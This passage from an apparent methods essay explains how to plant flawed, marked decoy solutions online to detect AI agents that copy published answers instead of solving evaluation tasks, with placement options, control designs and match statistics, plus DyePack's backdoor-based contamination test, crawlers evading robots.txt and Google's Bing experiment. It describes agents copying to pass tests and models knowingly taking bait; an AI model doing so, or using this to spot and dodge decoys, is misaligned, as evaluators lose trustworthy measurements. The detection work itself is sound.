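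The timing of exposure had the largest effect. The agent adopted the false document's conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the document was present before the research began, and in 85.5% when it arrived just before the agent wrote the report. Zhu and colleagues suggest that earlier exposure leaves more time for other sources to contradict or displace the false one. By the same reasoning, an agent that searches the web only after its own attempts have failed, with little time left, may be especially likely to leave an error uncorrected.

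The most useful result for decoys is that models often adopted falsehoods during a long piece of research, even though they could identify the documents containing them as false when that was their whole task. Before the experiment, Zhu and colleagues had five models with web search examine each document, and kept only those that all five classed as misleading. The five included the three models that ran the research agents.

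More checking helped, but not reliably. Without any defence, DeerFlow adopted the false conclusion in 60–76% of reports, depending on the model. An instruction to verify everything important lowered this to 37–57%, and having a second agent check the finished report claim by claim lowered it to 20–58%. With both defences the range was 15–62%, and one model adopted the false conclusion more often than with either defence alone.

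These results make it likely that some planted errors would survive in agents' work, but the percentages do not transfer to code or mathematics. A program comes with tests that the agent can run, and many coding agents run them routinely. Of the three designs, the faulty step is probably the closest match, because finding it requires the agent to question an argument whose conclusion is right.

### Suspicion does not always lead to avoidance

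An agent might also suspect a decoy and use it anyway. The evidence for this comes from computer security. *Honeyquest* (Kahlhofer, Achleitner and colleagues, 2024) used a questionnaire to measure how tempting different traps are. Its 47 participants saw file listings, web traffic and similar material, some containing bait such as a file named "keys.json". They marked the lines they would attack and the lines they thought were traps.

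In the 2026 study *Honeyquest for LLMs*, Prinos, Brush and Denton of the security company Horizon3.ai gave the same kind of test to 21 language models. The company's white paper *Hacking the Hackers* (2026) reports that the models took the bait 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for people. Even when a model's reasoning mentioned a possible trap, the model took the bait 73.4% of the time and avoided it only 20% of the time. Models whose reasoning mentioned possible traps more often were no better at avoiding them. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised a trap in 98% of its reasoning and fell for 73% of the traps, while Llama 4 Maverick recognised 10% and fell for 68%.

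Some of the difference between models and people may arise because models mark lines more readily. The models also identified real weaknesses more often (77.6% compared with 44%). Kahlhofer and colleagues count an answer as a match if any of its marks falls on the relevant line, so anyone who marks more lines will find more weaknesses and also hit more traps.

In one of the white paper's examples, Kimi K2.5 identified two lines as likely honeypots, then marked a third line for attack without suspecting that it was also a trap. If the study counted many such cases, the 73.4% figure exaggerates how often models knowingly attack traps.

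In *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, the blogger hrbrmstr (2026) notes that each model answered in a single turn, without tools or memory. An agent loses nothing by marking a suspicious line in a questionnaire, but it can lose its score by submitting a program with a known error. hrbrmstr also points to conflicting results from Tracebit, where telling AI attackers that there might be decoys sharply reduced their success.

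Horizon3.ai sells security services, and its page for the white paper addresses security executives and teams who might buy them, which is a reason to wait for independent replication. Even if replicated, the 73.4% would be a poor estimate of how often an agent would submit an error it had noticed, because the study's lures were very different from a flawed solution. An agent that suspects a faulty program can repair it and still benefit from the rest, while an attacker that suspects a fake password can only try it or leave it alone.

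### Making copies visible after a repair

Testers can measure how often an agent repairs the planted error by running it in a closed environment where its search returns the flawed program among ordinary pages, then counting how many of its copies still fail at 4,177 minutes. The agent should find the program through its own search, as it would in the real test, because timing had a large effect in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. Pasting the program into the instructions would probably change how often the error survives.

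A decoy can also include harmless distinctive features alongside the error. An agent that fixes the harbour program by raising $K$ has no reason to stop packing the arrival and the stay into one number, or to rename `in_port`. These features are weaker evidence than the failure at 4,177 minutes, since other programmers might choose them, but the tester can look for them in programs that work. If the tester can read the log, a repair may be stronger evidence than the original error, because an agent that writes "the constant 4,177 is too small" has plainly read the decoy.

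Warning agents about decoys could defeat the measurement. In the comments on Merriam's story at Daily Nous, the philosopher Douglas Portmore suggested telling students that false answers were online, but not where, to discourage them from looking. A similar warning might deter an agent from copying, or it might lead the agent to copy but check more carefully. Either would reduce the number of matching errors, so the tester could not tell from that number which had happened.

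## Where to place a decoy so that the tested agent finds it

A decoy can reveal copying only if its contents reach the agent. If the agent never sees the harbour program, its own program will contain neither the 417 nor the failure at 4,177 minutes, and the tester won't learn whether the agent would have copied. So testers need to know how a published page reaches the agent's context, and at which points they can observe it.

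### From publication to the agent's context

An agent usually finds a new web page through a search engine. The engine's crawler, a program that downloads pages and follows their links, must first find the page's address. Testers can speed this up by linking to the page from a site the crawler already visits. The engine may then add the page to its index, the collection it searches for each query, but engines leave out many of the pages they crawl.

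The page also has to rank well for the agent's queries. The tester can predict those queries by running the agent on the task before publishing the decoy and saving its searches. Once the decoy is indexed, the tester sends the same queries through the agent's search tool and notes where the decoy appears. Checking on an ordinary search page is less reliable, since the agent's tool may use a different engine.

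The decoy for the harbour task could rank too low in search results for an agent to find. The task is a disguised version of a common programming exercise about trains and platforms, so an agent that searches for the general method will get long-established pages about that exercise, and a new page about berths may not appear at all. The decoy would rank higher if the task had unusual details that agents are likely to include in their queries.

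A short answer such as "17 berths" fits in a search-result snippet, so an agent can copy it without opening the page or sending a request to the tester's server. A whole program rarely fits in a snippet. Even if the agent opens the page, its tool may use a stored copy instead of downloading the page again, so the server may still receive no request.

| Stage | What the tester can observe | What the tester can miss |
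|---|---|---|
| Crawling | Requests in the server log | Crawlers that hide their identity |
| Indexing | Whether a search for the exact title finds the page | Whether other engines list it |
| Ranking | The decoy's position for saved queries | Its position for queries the agent has not used before |
| Snippet | The list of results in the agent's trace | Any use of the snippet, if the trace is private |
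| Page opened | A request in the server log and a visit in the trace | Use of a stored copy, if the trace is private |
| Text reaching the model | The tool's output in the trace | Details that a summary dropped, if the trace is private |

The trace, the agent's own log of its searches and visits, is the best of these records. Without it, the tester depends on the server log, which lists each request's time, page, network address and user agent (a line of text in which the visiting software identifies itself). Software can put anything in that line, so the tester should also check whether the network address belongs to the company named there.

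To make the server log more informative, the tester can give the same page several addresses with different random endings and post each one in a different place. A request for an address that appears only in one forum post probably came from software that had read that post. If the tester controls the agent's search tool, each run can have its own address, so a request also identifies the run.

Losses along the way can make an agent look more honest than it is. Imagine that the decoy appears in the agent's results in 50% of runs, that the agent opens it in 60% of those, and that the important part of the program reaches the model in 80% of those. The share of runs in which the agent has a chance to copy it is

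$$0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.24$$

Suppose the agent finds the decoy program in 24 of every 100 runs and copies it, mark included, in half of those. The mark will then appear in 12 of every 100 runs. The 12% figure measures how often copying occurs under these search conditions, while the 50% figure measures how often the agent copies a solution it has found. To report both, the tester needs to know in which runs the agent found the decoy.

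### Four places to put a decoy

The ratings in this table are judgments based on how each placement works, since no published trial appears to have compared all four.

| Placement | Realism | Control | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open web | High: the agent finds the page through ordinary search | Low: the engine sets the ranking, and anyone can repost the page | Any agent whose search tool covers the page, and everyone else |
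| Public repository or dataset host | High: agents already look for solutions there | Low to medium: the tester controls the files but not the site or other people's copies | Agents that can search or download from the site, and its other users |
| Private copy of part of the web | Medium: real pages, but a limited selection | High: every run sees the same pages | Only agents that the tester can connect to the copy |
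| Search tool that inserts the decoy | Medium to high: live results with one false entry | High: the tester chooses the runs and the ranking | Only agents that use the tester's search tool |

The open web is the obvious place for a decoy when testing a commercial agent with built-in search, because the tester can't change what the search tool returns. However, the tester can't easily hide the decoy from selected runs, and its search ranking may change during the test.

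A decoy can go on a public host such as GitHub or Hugging Face, which agents visit without prompting, as Poolside's and Perplexity's did. However, the host keeps the detailed server logs, so the tester may see only a count of visits or downloads. Some search tools may also be unable to read parts of these sites, as Han and colleagues suspected.

To make a private copy of part of the web, the tester runs the agent on the live web several times and saves the search results and the pages it opens. The tester then adds more pages on the same subjects, builds a small search engine over the collection, and connects the agent to that instead of the internet. The tester prepares two versions of the collection that are identical except that one contains the decoy, so comparing the agent's behavior on them shows the decoy's effect.

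A private copy of the web is incomplete. An agent that searches for something the tester did not save will get poor results, and may then behave differently than it would on the live web. A larger collection reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The tester also has to block all other network access, or the agent may reach the live web anyway.

A tester can insert the decoy through the agent's search tool while still letting the agent search the live web. The tool forwards the agent's query to a real search engine, then replaces one of the results with the decoy's title, address and snippet. If the agent opens that address, the tool supplies the page from the tester's computer, so nobody else can find it. Zhu and colleagues inserted their false documents into search results in much the same way.

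This placement is the best for measuring how often an agent copies a solution it has found, because the tester can decide at random which runs receive the decoy. It can't measure how often the agent would have found one, because the tester chose the ranking. Shah and Ozgur always put their false article at the top, where agents are especially likely to see it. A more realistic test would put the decoy where real published solutions to similar tasks rank.

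The inserted decoy also has to withstand checking. An agent might search for other pages on the decoy's site, or download the page with a command-line program instead of the search tool. If the site doesn't exist outside the tool, the agent could notice. The tester can avoid this by inventing a few ordinary pages for the site and sending all the agent's network traffic through the software that inserts the decoy.

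### Reddit's test post

A match is more informative when the content could have reached the agent by only one route. Two companies have tried to create such a route on the live web. Both were investigating access to their own or their customers' websites, not copying of solutions, but their tests show how hard it is to close every other route.

According to Reddit's *Complaint* (2025), filed in a New York federal court that October, Reddit published a test post that only Google's crawler could reach, and within hours Perplexity's search product could reproduce its contents. Reddit, which licenses its content to Google but not to Perplexity, argues that Perplexity or one of the three data companies also named in the suit (SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy) must have scraped the post from Google's results.

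Reddit's other evidence identified the route less directly than the test post, which was meant to show where Perplexity got the content. Reddit alleges that Perplexity's citations of Reddit rose forty-fold after it told Perplexity in May 2024 to stop using its content. That increase shows that Perplexity was using more Reddit content, or at least crediting it more often, but it doesn't show where the content came from.

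Somebody could in principle have found the post in Google's search results and repeated it elsewhere. Only Google's crawler could access the post itself, but SerpApi (2026) argues in its defence that the results pages remain open to human users. A repost within hours is unlikely for an obscure test post, but Reddit's description of the test doesn't mention a search for reposts.

Scrapers were a much bigger gap. According to figures that Reddit subpoenaed from Google and cited in its complaint, the three data companies retrieved about 3.1 billion results pages containing Reddit content in two weeks of July 2025. Search Engine Land's *Reddit sues Perplexity, SerpApi over scraping Google Search data* also links SerpApi's business with OpenAI to the appearance of Google results in ChatGPT. A page open only to Google's crawler can therefore reach other companies' products through suppliers the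 tester may not know about.

Perplexity replied publicly on the day of the filing. PPC Land's *Perplexity denies training AI models as Cloudflare documents stealth crawlers* reports that the company said it "does not train AI models on content" and that it summarises Reddit discussions and cites them. Search Engine Journal's *Perplexity Responds To Reddit Lawsuit Over Data Access* notes that it is unclear whether this answers Reddit's specific allegations. Denying training does little to explain the test post, since a product that reproduces a post within hours has almost certainly retrieved it.

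In January 2026, Perplexity's lawyers argued that a long "daisy chain" separated the company from the alleged misconduct and that buying scraped data does not create liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims* (2026). They later argued that the test post shows only that Perplexity "received it" from another defendant, as Reddit's *Plaintiff's Consolidated Response in Opposition* (2026) recounts. Reddit replied that the court had to draw reasonable inferences in Reddit's favour at that stage.

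Perplexity has a point about the test post, which can show that content passed from Google's results into Perplexity's answers but not who scraped it. To establish that, Reddit needs other evidence, such as the business relationship between Perplexity and SerpApi. A tester checking whether an agent copied a solution usually doesn't need to know whether the agent's developer or a supplier fetched the page.

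The case is still unresolved. On July 31, 2026, the judge largely refused to dismiss it (Weld, *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*, 2026). According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), he let Reddit proceed with its main claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law against bypassing technical protections on copyrighted works. He also kept a conspiracy claim, but dismissed the unfair competition and unjust enrichment claims and one of the claims about supplying scraping tools.

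At this stage the judge considered only whether the allegations were plausible, not whether they were true, so the ruling does not confirm the result of the test post. Koenig's *Legit Purpose, Int'l Home Can't Stop Reddit Scraping Claims* (2026) reports that in December the judge also largely refused to release Oxylabs from the case. The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World reports that the case is proceeding without AWMProxy, which Reddit has been unable to find, and that Perplexity has raised a free-speech defence.

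### Cloudflare's unindexed domains

*Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, by Corral, Singhal and colleagues, describes a 2025 test by Cloudflare, a company that protects websites and delivers their pages. The researchers bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed. They set each domain's robots.txt file, which tells crawlers what they may visit, to forbid all automated access, and they also blocked Perplexity's two declared crawlers. When they then asked Perplexity about the domains, it gave detailed information about their contents.

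Cloudflare handled the traffic to these sites, so Corral and colleagues could look for the visits that supplied the answers. They report that when they blocked the declared crawlers, requests arrived from software that identified itself as an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac. It switched between network addresses outside Perplexity's published list. Across Cloudflare's network, they attributed 3–6 million requests a day to this undeclared crawler, compared with 20–25 million to the declared one.

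In the same test, by contrast, ChatGPT's crawler read the robots.txt file and stopped. When Corral and colleagues removed the prohibition but showed the crawler a notice that access was blocked, it stopped again, and they saw no further attempts from other crawlers. They do not report what ChatGPT answered.

Perplexity disputed Cloudflare's account. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that the post was a sales pitch and that the crawler it described did not belong to Perplexity. Cloudflare does sell tools for blocking unwanted crawlers, and it says in the post that customers who use them are already protected. This commercial interest is a good reason to want an independent repetition, especially since the post omits the number of domains and questions.

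The identification of the crawler is easier to dispute than the rest of the account, because Corral and colleagues relied partly on machine learning to recognise its traffic, and outsiders cannot check the result. But even if the crawler belonged to somebody else, that would not explain how the pages' contents got into Perplexity's answers.

Successfully blocking the undeclared crawler provided a partial control. Perplexity still tried to answer from other websites, but its answers were less specific and lacked details from the original pages. This suggests that the earlier details came from visits to those pages rather than from guessing. It would also have been useful to set up identical domains and ask no questions about them. Automated scanners often find new sites through public certificate records, so visits to these domains would have shown how much traffic was unrelated to the questions.

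Cloudflare's questions named the domains, so Perplexity did not have to search for them. That test shows what can happen once a product has an address, but not whether an agent working on a task would find the page by itself. Perplexity allegedly got Reddit's test post through Google's index and may never have visited Reddit. A server log could record the access that Cloudflare describes, but would not record the access that Reddit alleges.

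Neither test shows that an AI system copied a solution instead of reasoning. Both used a question about a page's contents, which nobody can answer without access to them. A search product is also meant to report what pages contain, even if it obtained the contents improperly. To test for copying, Reddit would have had to post a solution to a task that the product could solve without help, then give it the task without mentioning the post.

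ChatGPT's obedience to robots.txt also affects how to interpret a test that finds no matches. If a decoy's site forbids crawlers, an agent that obeys robots.txt will never see the planted solution. The mark would then be absent because the agent obeys robots.txt, not because it prefers to solve tasks itself.

### Controls for a placement test

A control task has no decoy but is otherwise similar to the task that does. The control for the harbour task could be to find the fewest charging points that a fleet of electric buses needs. The two tasks should be about equally difficult, and the web should contain about as much help with one as with the other. It is best to prepare, say, 40 such tasks and draw lots to decide which 20 get a decoy. Otherwise the tester might unconsciously give decoys to the tasks on which the agent seems most likely to copy.

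The tester should write a marked solution for each of the 40 tasks but publish only half of them, keeping the other 20 tasks as controls. If marks from the unpublished solutions also turn up in the agent's programs, the marks are less unusual than the tester thought. If the agent solves far more of the tasks with published decoys than of the controls, it is probably depending on the decoys, even where their marks have not survived in its programs.

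An unmarked copy of the same solution shows whether the mark changes the agent's behaviour. The unmarked harbour program could multiply each time by 2, a more natural choice than 417. If the agent opens the two pages equally often but uses the marked one much less, the strange number may be the reason. For a flawed decoy, the unmarked copy can be the corrected program, like the correct sentence in Luo and Peng's experiment.

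The agent must not see both the marked and unmarked versions in the same run, because it could copy the program from the unmarked page without being detected. Keeping the versions apart is hard on the open web, but a tester who uses a private copy of the web or a tool that inserts results can assign one version to each run.

Before publishing the decoy, the tester needs to search for its mark to confirm that it is new. Searching for 417 alone is useless because the number appears on millions of pages, so the tester should search for the whole line of code that uses it, or for an invented term such as "Varrow tally". Ordinary search engines cover code poorly, so the tester should also search the main code hosts, and keep a dated record of the queries and results. An empty search shows only that those services did not list the mark, so the tester still needs to run the agent with the decoy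 blocked.

The tester should decide before the test starts when to remove the decoy. Removal limits the harm the decoy can do, and setting the date in advance prevents the tester from leaving the page up until enough matches have accumulated. It also divides the runs into three periods: before publication, while the decoy is online, and after removal. If the decoy is the source of the mark, matches should appear only after publication and become rarer after removal.

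Matches may continue after the removal date, because search engines and agents' tools can keep stored copies. The tester can keep sending the saved queries and note when the decoy disappears from the results. The developer of a commercial agent may also update the model or its search tool between periods. Running the control tasks throughout would show whether the agent's behaviour had changed for reasons other than the decoy's removal.

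The tester should also wait until after the last run to describe the test in public. Corral and colleagues expected that the crawling they had observed would "almost certainly change" once their post went live. An article that quotes the decoy's mark can also create a new route to the decoy, and may rank higher than it in search results.

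## Calculating whether a match means copying

A match between an agent's program and a decoy may be a coincidence, and the absence of a match may only mean that the agent never found the decoys. To work out how likely each explanation is, a tester needs many tasks, several kinds of control run and an estimate of how often the planted errors occur without copying.

### Setting up the trial

Suppose the tester writes 80 tasks like the harbour one, each with a flawed solution. As in the placement test, the tester publishes a random half of the solutions and keeps the other 40 private as controls. Braun faced a similar problem when comparing questions a model may have seen with questions it had not, and considers a random split before exposure the only exact way to make the two sets comparable.

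The agent attempts the tasks under three conditions: normal search, search without access to the decoys' pages, and no search. The table shows where matches should appear under each explanation. The last column covers the private decoys, which the agent cannot have seen under any condition.

| Explanation for the matches | Normal search | Decoy pages blocked | No search | Private decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
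| The agent copied from the decoy's page | Yes | No | No | No |
| The agent copied from a repost | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The model learned the decoy in training | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The agent makes this mistake on its own | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The matching script is faulty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The runs without search mainly detect decoys that the model learned in training. Blocking a page, as Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, doesn't stop the agent from reproducing these, because it no longer needs the page. If an error appears without search, but only on tasks with published decoys, the model has probably memorised it. If the private errors appear just as often as the published ones, either the agent makes such mistakes unaided or the script is wrong. Reading a few of the flagged programs should show which.

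A set of matches can have more than one cause. If the planted errors appear on ten tasks with normal search and on three with the pages blocked, copying from those pages probably accounts for about seven of the ten.

Some commercial agents don't let outsiders block a page or turn off search. The tester then has to rely on the private decoys and on runs from before publication. The tester can use those runs to rule out common mistakes, but not to distinguish a visit to the decoy's page from a visit to a repost.

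Before the first run, the tester writes down what counts as a match. For the harbour program, a submission could count as a match if its output is correct for a ship that stays 4,176 minutes and wrong in the same way as the decoy's for a ship that stays 4,177. The rule also has to cover ambiguous cases, such as a program that crashes or an agent that quotes the flawed code in a comment and then submits something else. A tester who decides these cases after seeing the results can easily count a near miss as a match.

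Whoever scores the programs should not know which condition they came from. The tester can remove the logs and any web addresses, shuffle the programs from all the conditions together, and restore the labels after scoring. The tester should also do the runs in random order. If all the search runs were done in March and all the blocked runs in April, an update to the model in between could look like an effect of the decoys.

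### Four matches in forty tasks

Now suppose that the agent attempts the 40 tasks with published decoys once each, with normal search, and that an agent which does not copy makes each planted error 1% of the time. Chance alone would produce 0.4 matches on average. If the tasks are independent, the probability of at least $k$ matches among $n$ tasks comes from the binomial distribution:

$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i}$$

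where $p$ is the baseline rate. With $n = 40$ and $p = 0.01$, the probability of four or more matches is about 0.0007, or 1 in 1,500. One match is nothing remarkable, since an agent that never copies would produce at least one in a third of such trials.

The result depends heavily on the baseline, as the table shows for the same 40 tasks.

| Baseline rate | At least 1 match | At least 2 | At least 3 | At least 4 |
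|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33% | 6.1% | 0.75% | 0.07% |
| 2% | 55% | 19% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| 3% | 70% | 34% | 12% | 3.1% |
| 5% | 87% | 60% | 32% | 14% |

If the true baseline is 3% instead of 1%, chance is about 46 times as likely to produce four or more matches. A mistake of that size is easy to make. If the tester runs each of the 40 tasks once with the decoy pages blocked and sees no matches, the baseline could still be well above 1%. A baseline of 7% would produce that result about one time in 20, and at 7% an agent that never copies would reach four matches in 31% of trials. To be 95% confident that the average baseline is below 1%, the tester needs about 300 blocked runs without a match, or seven or eight per task.

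One of Braun's results weakened in this way. His method looks for contamination in a model's internal activity and subtracts a baseline. When he treated the baseline as exact, the probability of getting so strong a result by chance in one test was 0.0075. When he allowed for uncertainty in the baseline, it rose to 0.0745, too high for most researchers to count the result as a finding.

Related tasks cause a different problem. Imagine that the 40 tasks are really ten ideas with four variations each, and that an agent which makes the planted error on one variation makes it on all four. The baseline is still 1% per task. But a single unlucky idea now produces four matches at once, and the chance of at least one unlucky idea among ten is

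$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 0.096$$

This is about 140 times the figure for independent tasks. Real tasks will fall somewhere between the two, so it helps to vary the subject and the planted error as much as possible. Unequal baselines are less of a worry, because four matches are no more likely than the formula gives as long as the tasks are independent and the average baseline is right.

The tester can avoid estimating a baseline by comparing runs of the same task. Suppose the agent does each task once with normal search and ten times with the decoy pages blocked. On four tasks, the planted error appears in the normal run and in none of the blocked ones. If access to the decoy pages made no difference, the one run with the error would be equally likely to be any of the 11, so the probability that it is the normal run all four times is $(1/11)^4$, or about 1 in 15,000. Any habit the agent has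 across related tasks would also show up in the blocked runs. With only one blocked run per task, the probability would be $(1/2)^4$, or 1 in 16, so the same four matches would be much weaker evidence.

### Choosing the errors at random

A tester can also build the baseline into the decoys. *DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this to detect training contamination.

Their method adds questions to a public test set, each containing an odd phrase, such as an invitation to trust your intuition. For each phrase, they pick one answer option at random and label it as correct on every question containing that phrase, whether or not it is correct. A model that trains on the test set tends to learn the link between phrase and option, which security researchers call a backdoor. Anyone who can query the model can then ask it these questions and note its most frequent answer for each phrase.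 If that answer is the planted one, the backdoor counts as activated.

As with the coin flips for marked decoys, the random draw makes a clean model's habits irrelevant. With $K$ options, a model that has never seen the test set has a $1/K$ chance of activating each backdoor. Because the draws are independent, so are the activations, and the chance that a clean model activates at least $\tau$ of $B$ backdoors is exactly

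$$P(\text{activated} \ge \tau) = \sum_{i=\tau}^{B} \binom{B}{i} \left(\frac{1}{K}\right)^i \left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)^{B-i}$$

This is the same formula as before, but now the baseline is known and the independence is guaranteed.

Cheng and colleagues tested the method on five open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They simulated contamination by training each model for one pass over a test set in which a tenth of the questions contained backdoors. The table shows the lowest false-positive rate at which the method detected all five contaminated models.

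| Test set | Possible answers | Backdoors | Activated in the weakest case | Chance for a clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 10 | 8 | 7 | 0.000073% |
| BIG-Bench-Hard (reasoning) | 7 | 8 | 8 | 0.000017% |
| Alpaca (open-ended requests) | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0.127% |

Alpaca has no answer options, so the planted behaviour there was a stock opening to the reply, such as "That is such a good question!"

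A single backdoor would have been a poor test. With ten options, a clean model has a 10% chance of activating it, and two of the five clean models did so on MMLU-Pro. Adding backdoors doesn't always help, though. On Alpaca, one contaminated model activated four backdoors when there were six, and still only four when there were eight. A clean model would activate at least four of eight 0.5% of the time, about four times as often as at least four of six. Cheng and colleagues print the figure for four of eight as 5.02%, but their formula gives 0.502%. Each backdoor needs enough examples for the model to learn it, so a small test set can support only a few.

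The guarantee covers only false accusations. The method can still miss a contaminated model if a developer removes the backdoors or the model fails to learn them. In most of their experiments, Cheng and colleagues trained the models directly on the test set, which exposed them to it far more than a few stray copies in a huge body of web text would.

DyePack was not designed to detect copying through search, but its random draw would suit decoys well. The flawed harbour program first fails at 4,177 minutes because of a constant that the tester chose. Suppose the tester listed 1,000 equally plausible constants for each task and drew one at random. An agent that had not seen the decoy would then have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching it. In a trial with 40 tasks, the probability of two or more matches by chance would be at most 0.0008. Two matches would be about as convincing as four with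 a 1% baseline, and the tester would not have to estimate the baseline because the random draw would set its upper limit.

### No matches in forty tasks

For a decoy to produce a match, the agent's search must return it, the agent must open it and adopt the solution, and the mark or error must survive into the submitted work. The probability of a match is the product of the four steps, each given that the earlier ones happened:

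$$P(\text{match}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{opened}) \times P(\text{adopted}) \times P(\text{survives})$$

Take an agent that is fairly prone to copying. Its searches return the decoy on 30% of tasks, it opens half of the decoys it is offered, it adopts the solution from 60% of those it opens, and the planted error survives in 70% of the copies. These figures are invented, but none of them is extreme. The product is

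$$0.3 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.063$$

Leaving chance matches aside, 40 decoys would yield about 2.5 matches on average. The probability of no matches is $0.937^{40}$, or about 7%. The agent would reach four matches, the number that gave the strong positive result above, in only 24% of trials. So a trial of this size would usually fail to produce strong evidence against an agent that copies more than half of the published solutions it opens.

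An agent that matches no decoys may still copy often. If it matches none of 40, the tester can be 95% confident that its true match rate is below about 7.2%. But with the other three steps as above, an agent that adopted the solution from every decoy it opened would have a match rate of only 10.5%. Since 7.2% is 69% of 10.5%, the result is compatible with an agent that adopts up to about two thirds of the solutions it opens.

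A result with no matches is even less informative when the decoys can all fail together. Suppose all 40 decoys are on one website, and there is a 50% chance that the agent's search engine does not list the site. If it lists the site, searches return the decoy on 60% of tasks. The average return rate is still 30%, and the expected number of matches is still 2.5, but the trial will produce no matches about half of the time. Spreading the decoys over several unconnected sites would reduce this risk.

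In this example, most decoys go unmatched because the agent never retrieves them. If the tester can insert decoys into the search results, as Zhu and colleagues did with false documents, that is a better use of effort than adding more decoys that the agent may never see. The probability of retrieval rises from 0.3 to 1, the match rate becomes 21%, and the average number of matches rises to 8.4. The agent then produces at least four matches in 98% of trials, and a clean result would rule out adoption rates above about 21%.

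The tester should also confirm that the trial can detect known copying. Morla and colleagues ran a similar check on their fairness benchmark. They planted a large bias in the data and confirmed that their method found it, which made the method's null results elsewhere more meaningful. For a decoy trial, the tester can add a few runs in which the agent is told to look for a published solution and use it. If those runs also produce hardly any matches, the decoys are too hard to find or their errors don't survive in the agent's output, and the main trial provides little evidence about copying.

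### Google's test of Bing

In the best-known planted test of a search product, Google checked in late 2010 whether Microsoft's Bing was using its results. Google first became suspicious over the misspelled query "torsoraphy". Google corrected it to "tarsorrhaphy", a kind of eyelid surgery, and listed the Wikipedia page about the surgery. Bing later listed the same page at the top without correcting the spelling. In October 2010, Google also noticed that the two engines' top results had begun to match more often.

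Neither observation was strong evidence, since two good search engines should often agree. Microsoft told Danny Sullivan of Search Engine Land that it had introduced a new ranking algorithm that October (*Bing: Why Google's Wrong In Its Accusations*). Sullivan also found that Bing listed the right definition for the misspelling "bombilete" and Google did not, so Bing could evidently handle some misspellings without Google's help.

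The planted test avoided this problem. According to Sullivan's first report, Search Engine Land's *Google: Bing Is Cheating, Copying Our Search Results*, Google's engineers made up about 100 queries that nobody would normally type, such as "hiybbprqag". They checked that both engines returned nothing, or at most a few poor results. Then they forced an unrelated page to the top of Google's results for each query. According to Google, quoted by CBS News, the page did not contain the query. From 17 December, about 20 engineers searched for these queries at home and clicked on the planted results, using Internet Explorer with the Bing toolbar and the Suggested Sites feature switched on. By 31 December, Bing had returned some of the planted pages for the same queries. Google counted seven to nine matches, depending on when it checked.

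The chance of a match without copying is so low that its exact value hardly matters. Even if Bing had a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the planted page for any one query, seven or more matches in 100 queries would occur by chance only about once in 70 billion repeats of the test. The result is conclusive evidence that something passed from Google to Bing.

Microsoft disputed that this was copying. "We do not copy results from any of our competitors," wrote Yusuf Mehdi, a senior vice president, in Bing's *Setting the record straight* (2011). He said that Bing used anonymous records of its customers' clicks as one of more than a thousand inputs to its rankings. He called Google's test a "honeypot" attack and compared it to click fraud, in which spammers use fake clicks to manipulate results. Harry Shum and Stefan Weitz of Bing later told Search Engine Land that the company had no signal specific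 to Google. Its software recorded searches on many sites, including Amazon and eBay, and treated the next page each user visited as a possible answer.

This reply accepts that clicks on Google's results could affect Bing's. In *My thoughts on this week's debate*, the Google engineer Matt Cutts said the experiment had proved only that. The experiment did not show whether Bing was singling Google out. Cutts pointed to a Microsoft research paper that described extracting spelling corrections from the web addresses of search engines' result pages, apparently including Google's. The paper is evidence that Microsoft's researchers had targeted Google's corrections, but not that Bing itself did.

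A reader commenting on Cutts's post proposed a useful control, in which Google would also have put made-up words on ordinary web pages, each with a link to an unrelated site, and had the engineers click those links. If Bing listed the unrelated sites for the made-up words, general click records would be enough to explain the result. If it listed only the pages planted on Google, Microsoft's explanation would be doubtful. Google could also have left half of its planted results unclicked to test whether the clicks were necessary.

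About 8% of the planted results appeared on Bing, even though Google's engineers had made sure that they were clicked. Google could not explain why the rest did not appear. Microsoft said its algorithm often lacked enough confidence to use a signal based on so little evidence. With an 8% match rate, Google would have had roughly a 43% chance of seeing no matches if it had run ten queries instead of 100, and might have concluded that Bing was not using its results.

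The 8% is also weak evidence about ordinary searches, because Bing had many other signals to use for a common query but none for a nonsense word. Similarly, a decoy for an obscure task with no other published solution may catch an agent that would rarely copy on a task with plenty of legitimate help online.

### Testing many agents

Four matches by chance are rare for one agent but less rare across a leaderboard. If the tester runs 20 non-copying agents on the 40 tasks and accuses any agent with three or more matches, each agent has a 0.75% chance of being falsely accused. The chance that at least one is falsely accused is about 14%.

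The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false accusation among 20 agents below 5%, the threshold for each agent is 0.05 / 20, or 0.0025. Three matches (p = 0.0075) are no longer enough, but four (p = 0.0007) are. The correction holds even if the agents tend to make the same mistakes, which is useful because many of them share training data. The number of tests must include every comparison that could have led to an accusation. Trying three matching rules on 20 agents makes 60 tests, and checking the results every week until they look convincing adds more with each check.

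Comparing the extremes of a group causes a similar problem. In an early draft of their paper, Morla and colleagues divided the spread in scores among six demographic groups by the difference between two repeated runs. They got about 2.4, which they took for a substantial disparity. They later showed that the ratio would be about 2.25 with no disparity, because the highest and lowest of six random scores tend to be further apart than two random scores. A tester would make the same mistake by comparing the gap between the most and least suspicious of six agents with the gap between two runs of the same agent.

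### When copying is rare

The figure of 0.0007 is the probability of so many matches if the agent never copies. It is not the probability that the agent never copies, given the matches. To get from one to the other, the tester also needs to know how common copying was to begin with:

$$\text{odds of copying after a match} = \text{odds before} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

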